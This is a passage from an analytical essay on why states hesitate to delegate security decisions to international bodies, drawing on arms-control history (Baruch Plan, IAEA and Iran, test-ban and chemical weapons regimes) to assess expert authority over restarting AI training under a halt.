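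Two states that decide separately coordinate too little. If they let an international organization decide for them, their policies match more closely, but they also spend more on influencing the organization, because each state now has to persuade it even about the policy that state used to set for itself. States therefore delegate only if they are sufficiently aligned and fairly sure of each other's preferences.

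States may gain from delegating only when they can predict each other's preferences closely. In the basic model, the policies that the two states are expected to prefer lie 2 units apart. The *Supplementary Information for "International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation"* gives a formula for the greatest uncertainty at which delegation still benefits them. If the states care equally about matching each other and suiting their own conditions, each state's true preference must lie within about 0.26 units of what the other expects. This limit rises as states care more about coordination, but it stays below 0.4. At somewhat higher uncertainty, if states choose after learning their own preferences, only those with moderate preferences delegate.

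The effect of disagreement is less clear. In *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation*, which uses an earlier version of the model, Awad and Riquelme (2022) found that states whose preferences differ more gain more from delegating, because they coordinate so little on their own. Those states are also more tempted to ignore the organization's decisions, so the organization needs stronger enforcement powers. The conclusion that uncertainty discourages delegation appears in both versions and seems safer to rely on.

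For an AI halt, the model suggests that governments might accept more expert authority after a few years than at the start. By then, they would have learned from inspections how much computing capacity their rivals have, and from several rounds of negotiation how badly those rivals want to restart. But the model assumes that the organization knows less than the states and that states mainly want their policies to match. Experts judging a restart may know more than governments about whether training is safe, and rival governments may want an advantage more than a common policy.

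### Agents and trustees

Principal-agent theory treats an agent's independence mainly as a problem for principals to control. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European Union regulation, objected that this view doesn't fit governments that delegate to make their promises believable. An agent who always does what the government wants adds nothing to the government's own word. Such a government needs a trustee, an independent decision-maker whom it chooses for reputation and professional standards. It must actually give up the decision to that trustee. The political scientist Karen Alter made a similar argument about international courts.

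The two worked examples conflict. An override clause protects a government from experts who want to prolong the halt needlessly. But if the clause also lets that government restart early, its rival can no longer count on the halt, and the gain from avoiding a race disappears. A government may therefore have to accept some bias in the experts to gain its rival's trust.

Alter (2008), in *Delegating to International Courts*, distinguishes two purposes of delegating to judges. In other-binding delegation, judges mainly hold citizens, companies or officials to rules that governments have made. In self-binding delegation, governments let judges review their own decisions, which has much higher sovereignty costs. Across all twenty international courts that existed at the time, Alter found that three-quarters of the roughly 33,000 rulings, decisions and opinions dated from 1990 or later. Most of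 the growth appeared to be in other-binding work. Letting a body tell governments when they could restart AI training would be self-binding, so the rapid growth of international courts is only weak evidence that states would accept it.

She also suggests that judges respond more to what people expect of a judge than to the threat of punishment. A ruling that stays close to those expectations is less likely to cause controversy, even when it disappoints a powerful government. AI experts might behave similarly, but judges belong to an old profession with established standards. Testing frontier AI systems is a much younger field, so governments would find it harder to predict how an independent panel would decide.

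A body can make a promise credible even if governments keep some control over it. In Mookherjee's tax example, the government still decides how to reward its audit manager, but the arrangement works because the manager has a reason to carry out audits that the government would be tempted to skip. In an AI halt, states could similarly fix the experts' salaries and terms in advance, so that no government could threaten them over a particular decision, while keeping the power to remove them for corruption.

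### Competence and control

Control can also make experts less useful. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this the governor's dilemma. Competent agents are hard to control because their knowledge gives them power over the people who appointed them, but strict control keeps them from developing or using their competence.

In the example of the planned halt, suppose the government can appoint loyal officials who want exactly what it wants but can explain only half of the variance in research progress. If they decide, the government's expected loss is 4.5. Independent experts who observe everything but have a bias of 2 months give it a loss of 4, so they are the better choice. If their bias rose to 2.2 months, the loss would be about 4.8 and the government would do better with the loyal officials.

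Staffing an AI body would involve a choice of this kind. Many of the people best able to judge whether training is safe are employed by the companies that want to resume it, or own shares in them. Governments could exclude anyone with recent ties to these companies, but they would lose much of the relevant knowledge. They could instead hire these people and require them to sell their shares, but this would not change opinions they had formed at work.

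A long halt would also shift the balance. After several years of inspections and tests, the experts might understand the remaining risks better than any ministry. Governments could still have the legal right to reject the experts' conclusion, but no longer have staff who could tell whether it was wrong. To keep that ability, each government would need to pay for its own specialists throughout the halt, which larger states could afford more easily than smaller ones.

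## Why security decisions cost more to delegate

Many governments that let foreign judges rule on their tariffs would never let outsiders rule on their missiles. Bradley and Kelley attribute this to the subject matter, because security concerns the preservation of the state. Their explanation identifies which decisions have high sovereignty costs but not how those costs arise. Political scientists have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about which powers states will keep.

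### Errors that nobody can undo

Robert Jervis argued in 1982 that states find it harder to accept common rules in security than in trade, partly because a mistake about a rival can be fatal. Charles Lipson made a related argument about cheating two years later. A state loses some exports and can retaliate when a trading partner breaks an agreement, but when a military rival does, the loss may be so sudden and large that the state is unable to retaliate.

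Jervis and Lipson wrote about cooperation between states, but their argument also applies to expert rulings. A government can tolerate occasional bad rulings if the good ones outweigh them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body rules wrongly once in a hundred cases, and that a government gains 0.2 from each correct ruling and loses 1 from the wrong one. After a hundred rulings, it is 18.8 ahead. If it loses 100 from the wrong ruling instead, it ends up 80.2 behind, even though the experts are just as accurate.

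A government's own mistakes can also be fatal, which weakens this argument. If its ministries would get two cases in a hundred wrong and the experts only one, delegating would halve the risk. Irreversible errors are a reason to choose whoever makes fewer of them. They discourage delegation only if a government trusts its own judgement more, or suspects that foreign experts would take less care over its survival.

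Experts who wrongly prolong an AI halt can correct the mistake a year later, unless a rival has used the year to train in secret, but they may be unable to correct the mistake of wrongly allowing training. A government that mainly feared an accident would therefore object more to a body that could permit a restart than to one that could only postpone it, while a government that mainly feared its rival might object to both.

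Security losses are also harder to remedy than trade losses. If a state breaks a trade agreement, the injured state can later receive money or permission to impose tariffs. A state that loses a war may no longer exist, in which case no court can compensate it. Compensation for an invasion is possible in special circumstances. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid victims about $52 billion from Iraqi oil revenue, but a military coalition had to drive out the Iraqi army first.

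States can partly address this by protecting themselves in advance. A government that lets others decide about some of its weapons can keep enough other weapons to survive a bad ruling. Under an AI halt, it could keep chips and engineers ready to catch up quickly if a rival broke out of the halt. But the same readiness would help a government that wanted to break out itself.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

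Liberal institutionalists hold that international institutions help states cooperate without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they misunderstand why anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes cooperation difficult. In his view, a state cares most about how its capabilities compare with those of other states, because its security ultimately depends on them. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he writes that a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment" if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if it would gain a great deal itself.

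Grieco's idea can be written as

*U* = *V* − *s*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what a state gains from an agreement, *W* is what its partner gains, and *s* is how much the state minds the gap. If it gains 3 and its partner gains 5, the agreement is worth 3 − 2*s*. A state that doesn't mind the gap values the agreement at 3, but one with *s* above 1.5 would rather have no agreement. Grieco expected *s* to be higher in security than in economic matters.

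States have a reason to distrust even unbiased experts, because an unbiased finding can still help a rival more. Suppose an expert body finds that AI training can safely resume in March. If one state has twice as many chips ready in March as its rival, but the rival would catch up by September, the finding helps the first state more. Experts whose mandate covers only safety have no reason to consider this, but it may be the second government's main concern.

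Robert Powell replied in 1991 that states don't need to value relative gains for their own sake to behave this way. In his model, each state cares only about how well it eventually does. If the losses from war are small enough to make fighting worthwhile, a partner that gains more today can use that advantage to attack tomorrow, so cooperation fails. If the losses are too large, states can accept unequal gains. On this account, the subject of a decision matters less than whether the state that gains more could use its advantage to attack.

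States with nuclear weapons should then worry relatively little about unequal gains, since a war between them would be ruinous. The prospect of very capable AI could change this if a leading state expected that it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms control agreements rest partly on states accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint. Such a monopoly may not be possible, but governments that believe it is would have a strong reason to keep control over the restart.

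Relative gains also matter more when there are fewer rivals. If there are only two, any advantage one gains over the other is the other's loss. But a state with nine rivals of similar strength may fall behind all of them if it stays out of an agreement because one partner would gain more. An AI halt that effectively depended on Washington and Beijing would be close to the two-state case, in which concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most.

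### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines the information that arms control agreements require. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer an agreement that leaves each in the same bargaining position without the expense. A state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in, so fear of secret cheating, the usual reason given for rivals' failure to agree, explains little until we know why states keep inspectors out.

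Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over a disputed prize. One can try to arm and can choose whether to admit inspectors. The other can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. For an agreement to work, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, and what the inspectors learn must not lead the other state to prefer attacking or arming over keeping the agreement.

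Without inspections, an agreement is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *τ* is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in a given round, *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *G* is how much better off a successful cheater would be than one that is caught and punished. *S* is what the two states together save by having an agreement, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next round. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

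This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. The prize is worth 1 in each round, and the states value the next round at 99 percent of the current one, so all rounds together are worth 100. A conflict would destroy 1 of that total and leave the inspecting state with 59 and the other state with 40. New weapons would raise the other state's share to 44, and each attempt to build them reduces its payoff by 0.12. Satellites and spies detect 30 percent of attempts.

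If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each round, a detection rate of 20 percent is enough to deter it, and the states don't need inspectors. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 60 percent, and the states do need inspectors. But inspections also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict at the other state's expense, and in this example the agreement fails if that improvement exceeds 0.32.

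| Chance that cheating succeeds | What inspectors reveal | Detection needed | Shift in military prospects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No inspections | 20% | 0 | Agreement without inspectors |
| 20% | 0.05 per 10 points of extra detection | 64% | 0.17 | Agreement with inspectors |
| 20% | 0.10 per 10 points of extra detection | 70% | 0.40 | No agreement |

The required detection rate rises above 60 percent in the last two rows because the secrets strengthen the inspecting state's bargaining position, which leaves less to reward the other state for complying. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

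Their historical cases fit the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

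After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also organized his personal protection, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

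A change in the trade-off can also make an agreement possible. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. A later proposal allowed access to one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both governments came to see the risk as small and signed a treaty in 1987.

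Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, though few. Trachtenberg (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, written for an American think tank. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the status quo that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even bitter rivals save money if they can verify a limit. But the naval treaties collapsed in the 1930s after political changes in Germany and Japan, so rivals' aims seem to affect how long an agreement lasts.

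An AI halt could run into the same trade-off. Inspectors who check whether a data centre is training a forbidden model might also learn about military software or commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further problem in *Dual Use Deception*. When a technology has both civilian and military uses, states want to stop a costly competition without giving up the valuable civilian uses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring tools, such as small satellites and AI, can make arms control harder, because the information that verifies an agreement can also give a military advantage.

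The trade-off explains why states refuse inspectors better than it explains why they refuse binding decisions. Inspectors learn the same things inside a data centre whether their organization then issues a binding ruling or only a report, so a government that admits them but insists on deciding for itself must have another reason. The trade-off can even favour some delegation, because an independent body could inspect a site and tell the other side only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both states would have to trust this body to report cheating and to keep spies out. The concern about spies is reasonable, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for espionage.

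### Sovereignty as something that cannot be divided

These explanations all assume that governments weigh costs against benefits. Oates (2019), in *When delegation fails*, links failed delegation to the politics of indivisible sovereignty. The idea that sovereignty can't be divided goes back to early modern political thought. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a sovereign who gives away command of the army gains nothing by keeping the courts, because he can no longer enforce their judgments.

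Some people think that a binding decision on security by foreign experts settles who governs the country, and that no larger benefit can outweigh this. Opponents of a treaty can appeal to this belief even when the proposed delegation is narrow and useful, so a government that would accept the treaty on its merits may be unable to get it through parliament.

If governments are weighing sovereignty costs, they should become more willing to delegate when negotiators narrow the experts' mandate, add a right to override them or offer compensation. If governments instead refuse because they believe sovereignty is indivisible, these concessions should make little difference as long as the experts can still bind the state on any security question.

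But states have divided sovereignty many times. Members of the euro area gave control of their currency to the European Central Bank, although issuing money is an old mark of sovereignty. A belief that sovereignty is indivisible should have prevented this if it applied to all government powers. Hobbes's reason for singling out the army may explain why defence is different, but that explanation again depends on what a state would risk by losing control of force.

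### Large gains as well as large costs

Security cooperation also offers unusually large gains. Coe and Vaynman report that the world spent $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016, about 2.2 percent of global output. An agreement that cut this spending even slightly would save a lot of money, and one that prevented a major war would be worth far more.

Gains this large can offset a high sovereignty cost. In the race example in the previous section, a state with a sovereignty cost of 0.6 accepted a body with final authority if its chance of winning, *r*, was below 0.6. If every payoff and cost is ten times larger, the state accepts the body if 30 − 6 is greater than 40*r*, so the limit on *r* is still 0.6. A high sovereignty cost therefore doesn't predict refusal unless it grows faster than the gains.

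Some of the mechanisms could make states more reluctant to delegate security decisions. If a wrong ruling might end the state, the potential harm has no obvious limit, and if a state counts a rival's gain as its own loss, it benefits less from cooperation. But the harm from an AI accident might also have no obvious limit, so a body that made one less likely would offer equally large gains. Governments would have to compare two unlikely disasters with very little evidence about either, so their existing suspicions could easily determine whether they delegate.

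Cooperation can also bring enormous gains even when delegation adds little to them. If two governments could get most of the benefit of an AI halt without delegating, they would give experts final authority only if the extra benefit outweighed the sovereignty cost.

### What the treaties show

Treaty data can help show whether states delegate less in security. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a large dataset drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something. They most often delegate dispute settlement, frequently to an existing tribunal or court. *Dispute resolution provisions* (2016), a chapter from her later book on the project, reports that only about half of the agreements provide for settling disputes.

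These averages don't show how often states let anybody else decide a security question. They combine economics, the environment, human rights and security, and a treaty counts as delegating even if it sends only a minor disagreement to arbitration. Two other studies from the same project separate the four subjects. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) counts the agreements that give rights or responsibilities to bodies other than states, mostly existing international organizations. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala 2010), a draft paper on 235 agreements, examines who checks whether states comply.

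| Share of agreements that | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a role to bodies other than states (Koremenos) | 38% | 44% | 74% | 28% |
| Set up monitoring of compliance (Koremenos and Raustiala) | 58% | 49% | 57% | 62% |
| Have an international organization monitor (Koremenos and Raustiala) | 6% | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| Use on-site inspections, among those that collect compliance data (Koremenos and Raustiala) | 0% | 41% | 16% | 83% |

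Security agreements give outside bodies a role least often, as the theory of sovereignty costs predicts. But the comparison included only 25 security agreements, seven of which gave outside bodies a role. At the rate for economic agreements, nine or ten would have done so, and a difference of two or three could easily be chance.

The results on monitoring don't suggest a general aversion to outsiders either. Security agreements set up monitoring slightly more often than other agreements and use on-site inspections far more. International organizations monitor five of the nine disarmament agreements and member states monitor six, with some agreements using both. When Koremenos and Raustiala controlled for the problems that agreements were meant to solve, security agreements were not significantly more or less likely than economic ones to include monitoring. Monitoring depended most on whether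 states had trouble seeing what their partners were doing. In a typical agreement without other incentives to cheat, this difficulty raised the predicted chance of monitoring from 44 to 92 percent.

States therefore seem willing to let outsiders establish facts about security, at least in the treaties they sign. This fits the distinction between a finding and a decision, since a government that wants to know whether its rival is cheating needs inspectors but doesn't need them to decide how to respond.

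States might also delegate less in security because they have less need to. Koremenos classified the problems that each agreement addressed. About a third of the economic agreements dealt with a commitment problem, such as when a government wants to assure foreign investors that its successors won't seize their property. None of the 25 security agreements did. Since solving commitment problems is one of the main reasons to give decisions to an independent body, economic agreements might delegate more even if the sovereignty costs were equal.

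The data on powerful states, which should have more to lose in security, are also inconsistent. Koremenos found no relationship between delegation and having a superpower among the signatories. Hooghe and Marks found that organizations delegate less when one member is much more powerful than the rest. Both findings could be correct, because Koremenos studied treaties, many of which create no organization, while Hooghe and Marks studied standing organizations. A dominant state may accept arbitration in a particular treaty but resist a strong permanent secretariat.

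Hooghe and Marks scored international organizations on delegation and pooling for 2010, and the two scores were unrelated (*r* = 0.02). Two of the organizations deal with security: NATO, the Western military alliance, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Both scored zero on pooling, so no member could be outvoted on any of the matters covered. Both scored 0.28 on delegation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The delegation score reflects what the staff may initiate, such as a draft budget or a policy proposal, and does not measure who can order the use of force.

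These scores do not by themselves show that security is special, because the Southern African Customs Union and the Benelux union had exactly the same two scores and neither is mainly concerned with security. However, organizations with many members usually pool more, because giving every member a veto makes deadlock likely, and the OSCE still kept unanimity throughout with 56 members in 2010. Sovereignty costs in security might explain this, but so might the breadth of the OSCE's work, since Hooghe and Marks found that organizations with wider responsibilities pool less.

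The International Authority Database, which Michael Zürn, Alexandros Tokhi and Martin Binder presented in 2021, scores functions such as making rules, monitoring and enforcement separately. Researchers could use it to check whether security organizations are weak in every function or mainly in those that bind states.

### Agreements that nobody signed

All these datasets leave out failed negotiations. If governments reject a treaty because somebody insisted on a binding expert body, the treaty never enters the sample. This selection problem can hide the refusals that sovereignty costs are supposed to explain.

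The share of signed security treaties that delegate doesn't show how often states refuse to delegate. States might negotiate 20 treaties, ten of which need a body with binding powers. If they reject eight of those ten and sign the rest, two of the 12 signed treaties delegate, or 17 percent. The share would be the same if states negotiated only 12 treaties, two of which needed such a body, and signed them all. But states would have refused delegation in 80 percent of the cases that needed it in the first scenario and in none in the second.

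The same problem affects the high rate of on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that states sign agreements with inspections only when the inspectors won't reveal too much. If they are right, the treaties in the sample are those for which governments could tolerate inspections, and we can learn little from the inspection rate about how governments react to inspections in general.

Koremenos's sample also omits informal agreements, and it gives a minor treaty between two neighbours the same weight as a major disarmament treaty. If states handle their most sensitive security cooperation informally, or without registering it with the UN, the sample will understate how much of this cooperation involves no delegation.

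Studies of failed negotiations can recover some of the missing cases. Coe and Vaynman examined the interwar talks on armies and air forces and a failed American–Soviet negotiation in 1964 on freezing nuclear arsenals, neither of which would appear in a sample of signed treaties. But they asked whether states objected to being watched. To measure resistance to delegation, researchers would need to check drafts and cabinet papers from failed talks for whether a government rejected the inspectors or accepted them but rejected their power to decide.

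## Who decides in nuclear and chemical weapons control

The records of the failed 1946 talks on atomic energy show which powers a government refused to give up. The United Nations had created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve member states that January, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than any later arms control body has held.

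In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch wanted the Authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any government that tried to cheat. This knowledge would also help it tell dangerous activities from harmless ones, a distinction Baruch expected to change as the science advanced.

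Baruch also wanted the treaty to set severe penalties in advance, but under the UN Charter any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto a resolution, except on procedure. A permanent member that built bombs in secret could therefore have vetoed its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

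The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing a different treaty. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violators under their own laws (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The veto would remain. Washington would not have accepted this, because only the United States had any bombs to destroy.

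But the Soviet government objected only to some kinds of majority decision. In a newspaper report from the day of the final vote, Kihss (1946) quotes Gromyko as calling it "indisputable" that inspection bodies should decide by majority in appropriate cases. He objected to losing the veto when the Security Council voted on sanctions. Cables from Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how this position developed. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

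On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report kept the ban on vetoes and proposed that the Commission, a committee of states, determine when each stage of the move to international control was complete. That is the power most like deciding when AI training can restart, and even this very ambitious plan left it with governments. But the Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it.

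### Whether the veto or mistrust sank the plan

Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left, which makes it look as if one concession could have saved the plan. Some prominent Americans thought at the time that Baruch was fighting over something that didn't matter. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, a Security Council veto wouldn't stop the others from responding as they liked, including by going to war.

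Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had more than one sufficient cause. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The United States intended to keep its bombs until the control system worked, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. It could therefore have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe liken to a hidden American veto. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his.

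Mistrust seems the better explanation, because it would have remained even if Baruch had conceded the veto. But the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, and Gromyko was recalling events long after they happened. The Soviet offer to accept majority decisions by inspectors fits the idea that states object more to binding decisions than to findings, but a government that expected the talks to fail could make such an offer without giving anything up.

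### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded a decade later, has much weaker powers. It doesn't run nuclear plants, but checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out what happens if a state breaks the rules:

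1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, which consists of 35 states, calls on the offender to remedy any non-compliance that it finds. It must also report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.
3. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or take other measures.

The Board can cut off the agency's own assistance, but it can't impose economic sanctions. No state has a veto, because most decisions need only a majority of the members who vote. The states most advanced in nuclear technology get seats without election, but other members can outvote them.

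The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) notes that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds, but has considerable freedom over whether to make the finding and when to report it. In 2003, the Director General described years of undeclared nuclear work in Iran, but the Board did not find non-compliance until 2005 or report it until 2006. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused.

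### When an IAEA report lifted sanctions

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from these sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. The resolution requested that the IAEA report as soon as it had verified that Iran had taken specified actions, and provided that the earlier sanctions resolutions would end when the Council received this report. The IAEA reported in January 2016, and the earlier resolutions ended without another vote.

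The Iran case is a close precedent for letting experts lift a restriction, because no government could veto the result once the inspectors' report arrived. But governments had already negotiated exactly what Iran had to do, so the inspectors only had to check whether it had complied. The same method would suit an AI halt that ends automatically once a system passes a list of named tests.

The resolution let a state, not the inspectors, start the process of restoring sanctions. Any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a permanent member could veto that vote, any one of them could bring the sanctions back, and none could use its veto to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the vote to continue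 sanctions relief failed in September.

The European governments that started the process say the sanctions on Iran are back in force. Russia and China say those governments had no legal right to start it, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The default rule allowed sanctions to return without agreement, but the two sides still dispute whether anyone validly triggered it.

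### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The current case against Iran grew out of an investigation the IAEA began in 2018. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) describes how the agency kept asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. In a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, diplomats said the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, after a critical report from the agency on 31 May. The Board postponed reporting the finding to the Security Council.

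Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since questioned whether the agency was giving political cover to such attacks. Neither attacker waited for the Security Council to decide how to respond to the Board's finding, though the timing alone doesn't show that the finding led to the attack.

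Iran then suspended cooperation and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. By June 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the agency could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. In its resolution that month (IAEA, 2026), the Board regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance over the previous 12 months, but still did not report the non-compliance to the Security Council.

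The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after making the finding. It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the UN experts who monitor sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, after a procedural vote reported by the Iranian newspaper Kayhan (2026).

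| Date | Body | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | Adopted |
| June 2026 | IAEA Board | Demand access and an account of the uranium | 21, 3, 10 | Adopted |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | Adopted |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Extend the panel of sanctions experts | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed |
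| 27 October 2026 | Security Council | Hold a meeting on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | Adopted |

Russia and China voted against all five proposals. They lost every vote on the Board, but their two votes were enough to stop the experts' panel in the Security Council. A procedural vote in October passed with the same count because the veto doesn't apply to procedure. This allowed the Council to discuss Iran, but new sanctions would have needed both countries' consent. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely.

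The veto of the panel also shows that states may try to prevent findings as well as decisions. The panel could not punish anyone, but its reports could have embarrassed Russia, which the American ambassador accused of arms transfers with Iran. The ambassador said the United States would work towards an independent multilateral panel instead.

Iran could stop the inspectors from measuring, and no vote at the agency in Vienna could prevent that. Its ambassador to the agency said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran, Russia and China also objected to the referral, saying that Iran's case should "fundamentally remain a technical matter". They were arguing to keep the case in a body that had just outvoted them but could not impose sanctions.

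### Test-ban monitoring without a final judgement

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The International Data Centre in Vienna analyses the signals and sends the data and its analysis to member states. The Centre can screen out events that look natural, but the treaty explicitly leaves the final judgement about what happened to the states.

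Governments can reach different judgements from much the same signals. On 16 August 1997, instruments detected a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, and some American officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the CIA announced that autumn that it had not been a nuclear explosion. An international ruling might have ended the argument sooner, but it would have required the US government to accept an outside judgement while its own intelligence agencies were still undecided.

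A member that suspects a test can request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. China wanted a two-thirds majority, which would have meant 34 votes, while other governments wanted inspections to start more easily. After the first 25 days, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, vote to stop it. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against starting an inspection or, later, against stopping one.

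Nobody has used these powers, because the treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and at the end of 2023 it lacked nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had just withdrawn its own. The monitoring network operates anyway, so states have paid for its findings for decades while the council that could order an inspection doesn't exist. Sovereignty costs may partly explain the missing ratifications, but the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999, was also worried about maintaining American weapons without tests.

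On 9 October 2006, more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which the country had announced. The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. About two weeks after the explosion, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The network strengthened the evidence, but the Council had already acted, which it could do because none of its five permanent members wanted to protect North Korea from that resolution.

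### Chemical weapons as the hardest case

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shifts the burden to states that want to block an inspection. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and the inspected state can't vote. An inspection would go ahead even if 20 members opposed it, 12 supported it and nine abstained.

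A simple version of the theory would not predict this default rule in a security treaty, but several features limit how much sovereignty states give up under it. A state has to request the inspection, so experts don't decide whom to inspect. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see, which eases the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that he decides may threaten national security, although the convention gives him no such right.

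For more than 25 years after the convention took effect, no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that made a request might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. So although governments agreed to the rule, it is difficult to know how they would behave if inspectors arrived at a secret military site.

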